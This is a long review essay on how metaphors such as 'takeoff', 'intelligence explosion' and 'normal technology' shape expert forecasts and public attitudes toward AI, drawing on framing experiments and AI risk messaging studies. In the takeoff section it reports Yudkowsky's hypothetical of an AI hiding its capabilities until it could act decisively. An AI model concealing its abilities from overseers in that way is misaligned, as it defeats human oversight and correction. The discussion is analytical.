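Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world *sooner*. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that if two curves reach superintelligence on the same date, one climbing gradually and the other shooting up at the end, the gradual one is higher at every earlier point. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because the two camps don't agree on the date. Someone who expects a gradual climb ending in 2045 may expect weaker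 AI in every year than someone who expects a sudden jump in 2035. Both men were right about their own graph. They disagreed about which date to hold fixed, not about any fact about AI.

The word "slow" has caused confusion. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon admits to having long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took longer. Raemon thinks the term has led to a great deal of wasted argument and will mislead policymakers into believing they have more time. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". One reader commented that they had always understood "fast" differently, as referring to the slope of the curve.

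The quarrel over Christiano's economic test was also partly about definitions. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was willing to call this a fast takeoff if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as a doubling of world output. The test works well only for futures in which AI acts through the economy.

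Beneath the talk of takeoff, Christiano and Yudkowsky had a real disagreement about whether a nearly finished technology has nearly its full impact. Christiano thought that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is merely very powerful, and that it will already have transformed the world. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have perhaps 95 percent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 percent of the human impact. An hour before the first nuclear pile, in Chicago, went critical, it was almost critical but of little use as a power source. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has good reason to wait until it can hide everything, and then good reason to act. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI companies are trying to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky thought this only showed that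 things *might* go differently with AI.

The evidence since then on AI research favours Christiano. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems could complete only seconds-long research tasks in 2023 and can now complete tasks that take experts hours or days. These systems can't yet do everything a researcher does, but they have been useful enough for companies to give them a growing share of the work. The economic half of Christiano's forecast hasn't come true, because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. Yudkowsky's point about concealment is still untested, because an AI that hid its abilities until it was sure of winning would not show up in the research or economic evidence.

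### Who is flying?

Before an airliner takes off, the pilots calculate a decision speed, V1. They can still stop on the runway below that speed, but above it they have to fly. Airbus explains that V1 must be higher than the lowest speed at which the crew could still steer after an engine failure, because if an engine fails below that speed, they must stop. V1 must also allow for the second or so that a person needs to react to a surprise.

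AI researchers borrowed the speed and the climb from aviation, but not the pilot or V1, the speed beyond which a takeoff can't safely be aborted. Nobody has calculated an equivalent point for AI, and it isn't clear who would decide whether to stop. The phrase "takeoff speed" also makes the duration sound like a property of the technology, although companies choose how much computing power to put into it.

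The public might not know that a takeoff had begun. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for their own use. One professor expected that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them. The researchers disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response. These would partly serve the purpose of V1, the speed beyond which a pilot can no longer safely abort a takeoff. But one forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. V1 doesn't have this problem, because an aircraft's speed determines whether it can stop.

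### The case for "normal" technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt a product, and its spread through the economy. Different factors limit how fast each can happen, and they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and think AI is a tool that people can and should control without drastic measures.

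The obvious reply is that the feedback loop inside AI companies can run before hospitals and law firms buy anything. But Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. So both papers could be right, with very fast progress inside a few companies and slow change elsewhere.

Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions slow the adoption of AI. He observes that scientists can design a vaccine in a day while officials take much longer to approve it, and that a perfect self-driving car would still need permission to use the road. He concludes that the economy will stay on its old path until an AI no longer needs anyone's permission, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions will have time to adapt. They disagree about control, so measuring how quickly businesses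 adopt AI won't settle their disagreement.

"Normal" is also a frame, and Narayanan and Kapoor openly call it one. They say that "AI is normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription, so someone who accepts it as a fair account of today's chatbots may also take on a forecast and a policy. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so by their definition a normal technology can transform society, though in everyday English the word suggests that little is happening. Calling AI normal also raises the problem that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky, which is how to choose the past cases to compare AI with. Classing AI with electricity largely settles how fast one expects it to spread, but AI might do research on improving itself, which electricity could not.

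The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to a different image. In *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, published in September, Bryson (2026) wrote that AI would not "launch" in the next six months. She said that period would instead bring an American congressional election, along with existing crises of sustainability, inequality and war. She saw these as problems of governance and thought "AI" a bad name for them. If people insist on talking about superintelligence, she argued, it has been under way for the 10,000 years we have had writing.

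Bryson called the piece a rant, and in it she asserts more than she argues. As evidence for the long view, she says the human population has grown at an ever-increasing rate throughout recorded history, but that stopped being true in the late 1960s. Chan and colleagues could also accept her forecast without changing theirs, because they expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years, not on a particular date this winter. Her stronger point is that people watching a launch countdown may neglect everything else. That would be a good reason to avoid the launch metaphor even if AI progress did accelerate sharply.

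### What experts say when someone asks them

The large surveys are already old. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports the main result of the 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Views that change this fast go out of date quickly, including those the same survey recorded about an intelligence explosion.

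Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They had invited 182, and those who agreed were not a random sample, so the interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. When the term "intelligence explosion" came up, each researcher heard it defined as AI developing more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", producing exponential growth that eventually becomes self-sustaining and needs no human intervention. This definition is muddled, because growth is more than exponential if each round is faster than the last, and a researcher who took "exponential" literally might think the definition described the past decade.

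Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way, even though they disagreed about when the process would happen and how fast. Two disliked the term "intelligence explosion", and another defended "singularity" because he viewed it as an event horizon.

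The words may also affect who is willing to speak. One doctoral student said that academics who raise these scenarios risk being ridiculed as crackpots, although people discuss the same ideas freely in Silicon Valley. If that is typical, some of the apparent gap between companies and universities comes from what people feel able to say.

A larger project, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, shows how much can depend on wording. In its "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In its "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant but isn't transformative. The institute first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, pointed out that the institute hadn't asked the experts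 for a probability. They had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the *closest match* to reality, which came to 23 percent for "rapid" and 28 percent for "slow." The institute corrected its report in November 2025. A world with the research but not the novels could still match "rapid" best, so the 23 percent doesn't measure the experts' belief in the full scenario.

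*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a 2023 case in which respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 percent. When the institute asked for a "1 in X" chance instead, the median was 750,000 times smaller, or about 1 in 15 million. This shows that the format of a question can change the answers, but not whether the word "explosion" does. To test that, a survey would have to give some experts the metaphor and others a literal version, and none of these surveys did. Comparing the surveys doesn't help either, because they ask about different speeds and deadlines.

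### How much of the divide is about language?

Little of the experts' disagreement is about takeoff, if Fisher and Severini (2025) have read the debate correctly in *Making AI Inevitable*. They divide it into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, and weak ones such as Bostrom consider it likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts and predict slower growth, while strong skeptics think such forecasts aren't worth making.

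Fisher and Severini trace the divide to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can reasonably predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. They think science cannot answer any of them, and that people rely instead on metaphors and "folk theories" about history.

That seems right about the first question, which depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. But the forecast about automated research doesn't depend on that definition, because an AI that designs better AI has the same effect whether or not it counts as intelligent. The question about innovation can partly be answered by measurement, as the attempts to estimate r show. Forecasts can also be proved wrong. The physicist Theodore Modis, a sceptic who accuses Kurzweil of mistaking the middle of an S-shaped curve for an exponential one, predicted in 2005 that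 internet use would level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it is now above 90 percent.

Economists provide the best evidence that experts would still disagree without words like "takeoff". Fisher and Severini note that most economists avoid terms like "intelligence explosion" and write about productivity, wages and growth. Even so, some think AI could transform productivity within decades, while Daron Acemoglu, who won't forecast more than ten years ahead, warns against believing the hype.

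In a small study, the evaluation group METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced the metaphor with a number. They used "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. They asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction, how likely it was that any two-year period before 2029 would see as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians moved to 20.5 and 18 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what AI will be able to do, and both groups knew what evidence would change their minds.

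The study then asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability for each event was above 18 percent, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. "Takeoff" combines the question of speed with the question of whether extreme events would follow, since an aircraft that gathers enough speed leaves the ground. With 18 people the figures are only suggestive, but these forecasters came close to agreeing about speed and remained far apart on extreme events. The experts also generally took a threefold acceleration to imply human-level AI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did.

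## Can one metaphor change which policy people prefer?

Experts who have argued about AI for years are unlikely to change their minds because of one metaphor. Most voters know the subject only from headlines and short articles, so a metaphor might influence them more. The best-known experiments on whether a metaphor can change policy preferences are about crime.

### A beast or a virus

To check what their metaphors imply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real wild beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, for example with a vaccine or better hygiene. They predicted that calling crime a beast would make people favour enforcement (police and prisons), and that calling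 it a virus would make them favour reform (better schools and less poverty).

In the main experiment, 485 students read a short report about crime in an invented city called Addison. In one version crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and was "lurking in" every neighbourhood. In the other it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Of those who read about a beast, 74 percent mainly suggested enforcement, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, nearly everyone chose the statistics and only 3 percent chose the metaphor.

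Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated the experiment in several forms, mostly with Americans they recruited online. The table includes two later papers of theirs.

| What people read and did | People | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several metaphors, own suggestions (2011) | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| One metaphorical word, own suggestions (2011) | 253 | 71% | 54% |
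| The word alone, before a report without it (2011) | 236 | 64% | 65% |
| One word at the start, choice of what to investigate (2011) | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One word at the end, choice of what to investigate (2011) | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| One word, best policy from a list (2013) | 939 | 42% | 31% |
| One word, choice between two policies (2015) | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In the third row, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read that crime was simply "ravaging" Addison. This made no difference, so thinking about animals isn't enough to make people want more police. The word has to describe crime, and it has to come early. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think this is because readers use the metaphor to interpret what follows. For example, the crime report later mentions the city's weakened "defense systems", which could suggest either fences or an immune system.

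A metaphor might only affect which solution comes to mind first, and people might correct for this once they see the alternatives. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore gave people four or five policies to choose from. The gap shrank but was still 11 percentage points. In two of the three experiments, they also asked people to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____". Just under half could, and those who had forgotten the word were as likely to choose a policy that matched it as those who remembered. This suggests that people weren't deliberately reasoning from the metaphor when they chose, although they may have noticed the word and forgotten it a few minutes later.

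### Adding a version without a metaphor

These experiments compared one metaphor with another, so they couldn't show what people would have preferred without either. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a version of the report that said "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions without the language that supported the metaphor, so the city's "defense systems" became its "measures to maintain security". In their first two experiments, people ranked five policies both before and after reading the report.

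Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. The first three had about 250 people each and could easily have missed a small effect, so they ran a fourth with 1,026. They scored each person from 0 to 2 by counting the enforcement policies among that person's top two choices. The averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". The supporting language made no difference either.

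Reading about rising crime did make people want more enforcement. In the second experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before the report to 1.15 after it, and the researchers detected no additional effect from the choice of metaphor. Similarly, an article about an "intelligence explosion" might worry readers because of what it reports, and might worry them just as much if it used other words.

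### The dispute over neighbourhood watch

The original researchers replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015). One of the five policies was to set up neighbourhood watch programmes and do more community outreach. Earlier analyses had counted this as enforcement because people in 2011 rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014, Thibodeau and Boroditsky collected new ratings, which averaged 37. They reclassified the policy as reform and combined the relevant part of Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment with their own new experiment. With this change, 34.0 percent of the "beast" readers chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 percent of the "virus" readers. Under the old classification, the metaphor had seemed to have the opposite effect.

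The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify neighbourhood watch, but the result depends entirely on that change. Neighbourhood watch was the first choice of 32 percent of the "virus" readers and 20 percent of the "beast" readers. Among people who chose one of the other four policies, the published counts show that 43 percent in each group chose enforcement. This is a rough check, since the metaphor may have drawn people to neighbourhood watch. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky had made the same check on their 2013 data, and the effect remained.

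Their other new experiment is better evidence because it left out neighbourhood watch. In it, 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. Among "beast" readers, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of "virus" readers. Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor and reported a p-value of 0.039, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 4 percent of the time if the metaphor had no effect. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08 and a plausible range for the difference of slightly below zero to 16 percentage points. The experiment therefore suggests a small effect but does not establish one.

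They also objected that "problem" isn't neutral. People rated how severe each phrase made crime seem on a 100-point scale, giving "problem" 58, "virus" 78 and "beast" 80. If "beast" and "problem" had produced different answers, the cause might have been how alarming "beast" sounds rather than the image of an animal. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between "beast" and "virus", which are almost equally alarming.

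Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first experiment with 115 people, nearly all of them students. They report a successful replication, but the effect was statistically significant only when they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and excluded about a quarter of the participants, who had suggested enforcement and reform equally. The original study had included such mixed answers. Christmann and Göhring had also chosen their sample size to detect an effect nearly twice as large as the American one, so their sample was too small to settle whether the effect replicates.

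Together, the experiments suggest that a single word can sometimes change policy preferences, but by much less than the first results implied. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky emphasised that the metaphor made a bigger difference than political party did. In 2015, they estimated the metaphor's effect at 5 to 7 points and the gap between Republicans and everyone else at 10 to 20.

### A war or a race against climate change

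Climate change is more like AI risk than crime is, because it also involves a future danger that no single person or country can deal with alone. *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017) tested two metaphors for American efforts to cut carbon emissions. According to the news site The Conversation, 3,000 Americans read a short fictional news article online. The article described a "war against" climate change for some readers, a "race against" it for others, and the "issue" of climate change for a third group. The researchers also varied whether the article stressed goals for the near or more distant future.

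People who read about a war against climate change saw more urgency and risk than people who read about a race against it, and said they were more willing to save energy and make similar changes. This was true for both near and distant goals. Purchase College's *Framing the Argument for Climate Change* reports that the war version also increased agreement with the scientific evidence that warming is real and caused by humans.

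The group that read about an "issue" mostly gave answers in between, so part of the gap between the war and race groups may have come from the race metaphor making climate change seem *less* urgent. This doesn't show that "the AI race" makes AI seem less urgent. The race in the experiment was against climate change, while the AI race is usually between companies or countries, which gives each of them a reason to go faster.

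A war is also more frightening than a race, so the experiment can't separate the effect of war's specific implications from the effect of general alarm. It measured what people said they would do, not what they did or which climate policy they preferred.

War metaphors can also backfire. A 2015 study by Hauser and Schwarz, cited by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, found that warlike language about cancer reduced some people's intentions to prevent it. If the same happened with AI, a frightening metaphor could raise concern while making some sensible precautions less attractive.

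In a more recent experiment reported by the University of Oslo, 500 people saw real climate campaigns that used images of either war or sea life. Those who saw the war campaigns described their own views in more warlike language. This shows that people repeat metaphors they have just seen, which is a much weaker result than a change in policy preference. The campaigns also differed in ways other than the metaphor.

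### The average effect

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002), a meta-analysis comparing metaphorical messages with literal ones, found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and attitude change, equivalent to an effect size (*d*) of about 0.14. A later analysis of experiments from 2001 to 2015 found a correlation of 0.09.

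Sopory and Dillard's figure rose to 0.42 under the best conditions, when a message used a single new metaphor early on to describe something familiar. That would be a large effect, but the estimate is uncertain because their analysis covered about 29 experiments, and few of them can have met all these conditions at once.

The most relevant meta-analysis, published in 2019, covered 91 experiments on political topics, with 34,783 participants. It included only experiments that had a version without a metaphor, so it counted the four by Steen and colleagues but left out the original crime experiments. The average effect size was 0.11.

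If opinions of a policy form a bell curve and half of people support it, an effect of 0.11 shifts the curve by 0.11 standard deviations and raises support from 50 to about 54 percent. The table converts some narrower results in the same way.

| Type of metaphor and what researchers measured | Effect size (*d*) | Agreement rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| All types, all measures | 0.11 | 54% |
| Metaphorical words, all measures | 0.04 | 52% |
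| Metaphorical words, attitudes | 0.03 | 51% |
| Metaphorical words, beliefs | 0.27 | 61% |
| Metaphorical concepts, all measures | 0.22 | 59% |

"Metaphorical words" means experimenters replaced some literal words with metaphorical ones, such as "battle" and "attack" for politics. The average effect, 0.04, is tiny. Fewer than two readers in a hundred would switch from opposing a policy to supporting it.

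"Metaphorical concepts" means that a whole article treated its subject as something else, whether or not it used metaphorical words. For example, an article might cover an election as a military contest by concentrating on the candidates' tactics. The effect was more than five times as large. But an article about the candidates' tactics also gives readers different information from one about their policies, which may be what changes readers' minds. This result is better evidence for framing in Entman's broad sense than for metaphor.

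The evidence also doesn't show that repeating or extending a metaphor makes it stronger. The original crime experiments produced almost the same gap with one metaphorical word as with several, and the supporting language that Steen and colleagues tested had no effect. Sopory and Dillard found single metaphors more persuasive than extended ones. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reasonably suggest that metaphors could have larger effects in real life, where people repeat them and back them up with other information, but experiments haven't yet shown this.

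The gap between beliefs and attitudes may matter more for AI. Beliefs include how threatening something is and who is to blame for it, and attitudes include which policy people prefer. Metaphorical words had a moderate effect on beliefs and almost none on attitudes. The estimated effect on beliefs comes from 16 experiments and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.48. Still, the difference suggests that a metaphorical word could make AI seem more dangerous without changing what people want governments to do about it. The five experiments that tested whether metaphorical words changed people's intentions found no clear effect.

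Even these small averages may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. In the 2019 analysis, smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign of this bias. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, though that difference could be due to chance. Other checks were more reassuring. By one estimate, only one study was missing, and another check found no sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses until they got a significant result.

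The experiments may also underestimate the effect of metaphors in real politics. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors scholars examine in actual political speech and writing are typically more negative and extreme than those in experiments. Nobody knows whether the extreme ones are more persuasive or just more likely to attract scholars' attention.

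### When a metaphor has less effect

People who already have firm opinions are harder to influence. In Steen and colleagues' second experiment, those who preferred enforcement before reading the report had about 14 times the odds of preferring it afterwards. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that metaphors for crime affected Democrats and independents but had no consistent effect on Republicans, who already favoured enforcement. This probably reflects Republicans' views on crime more than a general resistance to framing. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite an earlier study in which Republicans were much more willing to support a charge for reducing carbon emissions when it was called an "offset" instead of a "tax", while Democrats supported it under either name.

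A metaphor is probably also weaker when people already know it, as Sopory and Dillard's result for new metaphors suggests. People have often heard of crime waves and wars on drugs, so another such phrase may not prompt any new thoughts. It is less clear whether a metaphor works better when the *subject* is familiar. Sopory and Dillard found that it does, while Steen and colleagues suggest that people may need a metaphor only when they don't already understand the subject. Both ideas are plausible, because readers must know something about a subject to apply a metaphor to it, but may ignore the metaphor once they know enough.

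Competing metaphors should also reduce the effect. Each participant in the crime experiments read only one metaphor before answering. Outside the laboratory, people may read about both an intelligence explosion and AI as a normal technology. The 2019 meta-analysis counted only the first message people saw in each experiment, so its averages apply to people who have heard only one side.

The averages are also little help in judging how long an effect lasts, because the analysis used only the first measurement after people read the message. In the crime experiments, that measurement came within minutes. An effect of a few points could easily fade by the next day, or grow if the metaphor influenced what people read next. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky let people choose one aspect of Addison to investigate, "beast" readers were more likely to choose the police or prisons. Reading about these might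 have given them more reasons to favour enforcement, but the experiment ended before anyone could read further.

### What this predicts for "explosion" and "singularity"

A metaphor can point people towards a policy only if they know what to do about the thing it refers to. Even "virus" can suggest more than one response. In 2013, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to guess which policy an official would support, given the metaphor the official used for crime. When the official called crime a virus, 40 percent chose enforcement, perhaps because people also talk about fighting viruses. When the official called it a beast, 87 percent did.

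"Explosion" should do fairly well on this test, because most people would agree that the time to act on an explosion is before it happens. The word should therefore increase support for preventive measures, such as limits on automated AI research, more than for measures that help society adapt afterwards. "Singularity" should do worse. Few newspaper readers know what a city should do about a singularity, so the word may make AI seem strange or alarming without favouring any policy. Before running a full experiment, researchers could cheaply check both predictions by asking people to match the words with policies.

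The effect should also depend on the audience. AI researchers have strong opinions and often use "intelligence explosion" as a technical term, so the phrase should hardly affect them. The effect should be largest for people who have no settled view and see the phrase in a headline before they read the details. Even for them, the crime experiments and the meta-analyses suggest that support for a policy would change by one to eight percentage points, measured immediately after reading. Their view of how dangerous AI is could change more.

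## What have experiments on AI risk messages found?

If "explosion" works the way "beast" and "virus" did in the crime experiments, it should move support for an AI policy by a few percentage points. No known experiment tests this directly, though an obscure one may exist. Researchers have mostly changed larger parts of the message, such as which danger people read about or whether an article was hopeful or worried. Their results show how far a whole message can move opinion, and a single word would probably move it less.

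### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics think extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination by biased systems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

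Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five news headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, all five were about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics.

People who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the standard deviation was about 1.2 points, which would be normal for such a scale, *d* was a little over 0.2. On a ten-point scale, also used in June, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

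Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In February, reading the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came in May, when readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction, and in the larger June experiment readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The June participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but expected the two to have about the same impact if they happened.

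This is good evidence that readers can worry about both kinds of risk. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where the critics' complaint has more force because space and time are limited, whereas a person can rate every risk highly.

### Which warning would make people act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. A sample of 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each question showed four of these messages, chosen at random, and people picked the most and the least compelling.

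Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result when it describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", because people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

These findings are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, because a message can lose to one about jobs and still make people more worried about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so the winning messages may not have made anyone more likely to act. Their test also recorded which messages people chose, not whether they signed petitions or contacted politicians.

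Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One mental-health message, in which a user recalls that AI was a good therapist but left them doubting reality, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's overall result. Without it, people picked the mental-health messages as best about as often as worst. Other messages about existential risk might also do better than the three tested, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than the approach.

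They offer three psychological explanations for the poor result. People avoid reminders of death, struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced, and underestimate exponential growth. The last explanation is relevant to the mathematical metaphors, because a forecast of self-improving AI may seem unrealistic to people who can't intuitively grasp how fast a process compounds. The word "explosion" might help by conveying speed, or it might make the forecast sound even more like a film. The test compared themes, so it can't show which explanation is right or what effect a metaphor would have.

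### Hopeful and worried articles

Other experiments keep the subject roughly the same but change the tone. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, all of whom read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing more. A second group also read a 426-word mock news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and a third read a 405-word article about the risks. Both articles covered the same areas of life. On education, for example, the benefits article promised personalised teaching, while the risks article warned that students might no longer learn to write.

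The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from the control group's, on seven-point scales.

| Question | Hopeful article | Worried article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support the further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No clear change | +0.21 |
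| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

The effect sizes can be estimated roughly from the group sizes and p-values. The worried article reduced support for developing AI (*d* of about 0.4) much more than it raised the importance people placed on regulation (*d* of about 0.12).

If a 405-word article of bad news shifts views on regulation by 0.12, changing one of its words to "explosion" would probably shift them by less. This is only a rough guide, because the article was mainly about everyday harms, and one about losing control of AI might have a larger effect.

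These results should be read cautiously for two reasons. The researchers removed anyone in the article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but they could not apply this check to the control group, which had no article to read. The remaining participants in the article groups may therefore have been more careful readers than the control group, which could explain some of the difference between them. The published results also give the same two figures, +0.24 and −0.67, for support for development and for whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

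A single sentence changes opinion much less than an article does. In an earlier national experiment, 58 percent of Americans who read no message supported the development of AI. Support was 59 percent among those who read a hopeful sentence, and 55 percent among those who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

The researchers classed the gloomy sentence as a "Pandora's box" frame, a category that also includes Frankenstein's monster and runaway science. In a master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) tested this category on 176 American students. Each read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. The versions used a social progress frame, a Pandora's box frame, both or neither. The Pandora's box version warned that insurers might charge customers more if they seemed depressed, and that employers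 might give bored staff more work. These are worries about privacy, not about technology running out of control, so the frame's name poorly describes what the students read.

Neither frame had a detectable effect on its own. Students who read both reported more hope and enthusiasm (p = 0.03), and Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more credible. That is possible, but the thesis reports about three dozen such tests, and one or two would probably reach this level by chance. With 44 students per version, the experiment was also too small to reliably detect most effects of a realistic size.

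Obozintsev asked the students what came to mind when they heard or read about AI, and most mentioned a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. Their answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet", the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. One short article was unlikely to change ideas they had picked up from years of watching films.

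*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports more recent experiments in Germany, in which 862 people read an article about a study where a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk, and it described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way. People trusted AI more after reading the progress version, and the precise, machine-like description increased trust further.

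In a second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or worried article about AI and labour shortages and then questioned a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. The article's tone affected their view of the chatbot only indirectly, by changing how afraid they felt. The effects in both experiments were modest. They show that a few descriptive words can affect trust in a chatbot, but neither experiment measured what people wanted governments to do.

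### Echoes and amplifiers

The closest thing to a test of metaphors for AI is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its survey experiments ran in three rounds between July 2022 and March 2023 and involved 7,867 American adults.

In the last round, 3,379 people each read one of 14 messages or no message. Two of the messages were nearly identical passages about AI bias. Both explained that AI finds patterns in data, that people are involved at every step, and that society is biased. In one passage, AI results "echoed" these biases and caused harm that "reverberates through our society", while in the other, AI results "amplified" the biases and increased harm. Each passage also had a version about AI serving the interests of the powerful.

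Compared with no message, the echo passage about bias alone led to a 1.75 percent increase in agreement that biased generative AI causes harm, but this increase was not statistically significant. The version about powerful people raised agreement by 6.5 percent. The amplification metaphor led to a 3.6 percent increase in agreement that biased AI causes harm and a 4 percent decrease in agreement that AI is unbiased.

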